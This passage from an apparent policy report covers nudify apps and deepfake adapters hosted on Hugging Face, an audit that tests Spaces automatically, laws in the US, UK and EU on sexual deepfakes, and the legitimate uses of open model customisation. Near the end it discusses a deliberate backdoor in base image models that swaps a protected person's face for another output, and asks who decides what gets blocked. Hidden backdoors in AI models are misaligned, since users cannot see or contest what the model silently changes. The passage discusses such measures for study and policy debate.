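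AI Forensics told Hugging Face about the findings before publication and took some of the company's comments into account. The company's public reply is known mainly through a 30 July letter from Senator Maggie Hassan, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). According to the letter, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem, but that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked the company to explain by 20 August what it had tried, how many tools it had removed and who is responsible for a Space (the host, its operator or the model's developer).

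On 5 August, AI Forensics added a prototype to the web page for its report *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those that can make such images. This doesn't refute the company's statement, because checking once whether an app can undress people is much easier than inspecting every picture that 1.5 million apps produce. But the easier check would be enough to enforce the existing policy against the worst apps, and running it on the few thousand most popular apps would probably cover most of the use.

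After action by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, Hugging Face had already changed its terms to require users to reduce the risks of models they upload, according to Digital Watch's *Australia moves to curb nudify tools after eSafety action*. The June 2026 audit suggests that the requirement had little effect on popular Spaces. France's high commissioner for children referred the new findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom, according to Loupia's *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (2026).

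Measures aimed at custom models cannot prevent much of this. An editing model can undress a person in a photograph without an adapter trained on that person, so a site could delete every deepfake model and still host the apps described in the report.

### Law in the US, the UK and the EU

Laws differ mainly in whether they cover sharing an image, making it, or supplying the tool. The table shows the laws as of July 2026 for sexual images of adults. Stricter laws apply to images of children.

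| | Sharing | Making without sharing | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | A crime under the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 | Not covered by that Act | Not covered by that Act |
| United Kingdom (England and Wales) | A crime since January 2024 | A crime since February 2026 | Moves against nudify apps, and an offence aimed at generators of child abuse images |
| European Union | Member states must make it a crime by June 2027 | Left to member states | AI Act ban, due to apply from 2 December 2026 |

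The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to take down such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Fanvue's *New Policy* (2026), a notice from a subscription site, attributes its own 48-hour rule to this Act and to Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026. The deadline applies to images, but an adapter is a file of numbers that depicts nobody until someone uses it to generate an image. A victim who finds a model of herself would therefore probably have to rely on the host's own policy. Some US state laws go further.

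Britain goes further in restricting the making of these images. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to. On paper, this covers a person who trains an adapter at home and keeps the pictures private, but the police would first have to find out about them. The Crime and Policing Bill, which became law in 2026, was introduced with an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce child abuse images, one of the few rules anywhere that treat a model file itself as illegal. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* also mentions British steps to ban nudify apps.

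The EU's Directive 2024/1385 requires member states to criminalise producing or altering sexually explicit material of a person and then making it available to the public without consent, so it does not cover a picture that stays on its maker's computer. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, the "Digital Omnibus", a newer package of changes to the EU's AI Act, would ban AI systems designed to create intimate images without consent and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against doing so. The European Parliament approved the package on 16 June 2026, but in July it still needed formal adoption by the Council, which represents the member states.

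The safeguards clause matters more for custom models than the design clause. Most deepfake adapters are not designed for nudity. They contain a person's face and build, and the base model or a second adapter supplies the nudity, so an uploader can truthfully say that the file is for ordinary portraits. The safeguards clause could cover an app that runs such a file. It is less clear whether it could cover a site that only stores the file, because the ban applies to AI systems and an adapter cannot generate images by itself. The AI Act as first passed also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, which may weaken the ban against individuals. Bouchaud and Semenzin note criticism that the ban's wording is too narrow.

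### What open customisation is good for

Any of these measures can also burden people who do no harm. Even before Civitai's ban, most adapters there were not flagged as depicting a real person.

Artists gain control that a hosted service doesn't offer. An illustrator can train an adapter on their own drawings, keep the file private and continue using it after a company changes its prices or withdraws a model. A small firm can train a model to depict its product for less than a dollar, and if it does so on its own computers, it can keep pictures of an unreleased design private.

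People whose surroundings rarely appear in the training data may gain the most from customisation. The data includes few captioned pictures of a village's festival costume, a local building style or a regional craft, and a large company has little reason to add more for so few potential customers. A user could fill such a gap with twenty photographs and an evening's work. No study seems to have measured how many shared adapters serve this purpose, and the tags on Civitai suggest that adapters for anime characters are far more common.

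Research also depends on open weights, including research that protects people. Park and Owens could train their detector on thousands of generators because anyone can download them. The tests of PersGuard and *LoRAShield* required models that outsiders can alter. AI Forensics could examine Spaces because their code is public, and could not have audited a closed service in the same way.

Few of these benefits depend on models of real people made without their consent, so a ban like Civitai's seems reasonable. However, a blanket ban also blocks satire, which 404 Media mentions as a possible legitimate use, and stops people who want a public model of themselves. A site could allow models with proof of consent, but when a few requesters on Civitai claimed to be the person depicted, other users had no way to check. Checking such claims would mean collecting identity documents from the people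 the system is meant to protect.

Measures in the base model raise a harder question of who decides what to block. Liu and colleagues expect requests from both individuals and government agencies, and the same backdoor that protects a private person could stop cartoonists from training a model on a minister's face. An uploader can see that an adapter has been deleted and contest the decision, but a user whose model produces Superman instead of the intended face may never learn who requested the backdoor.
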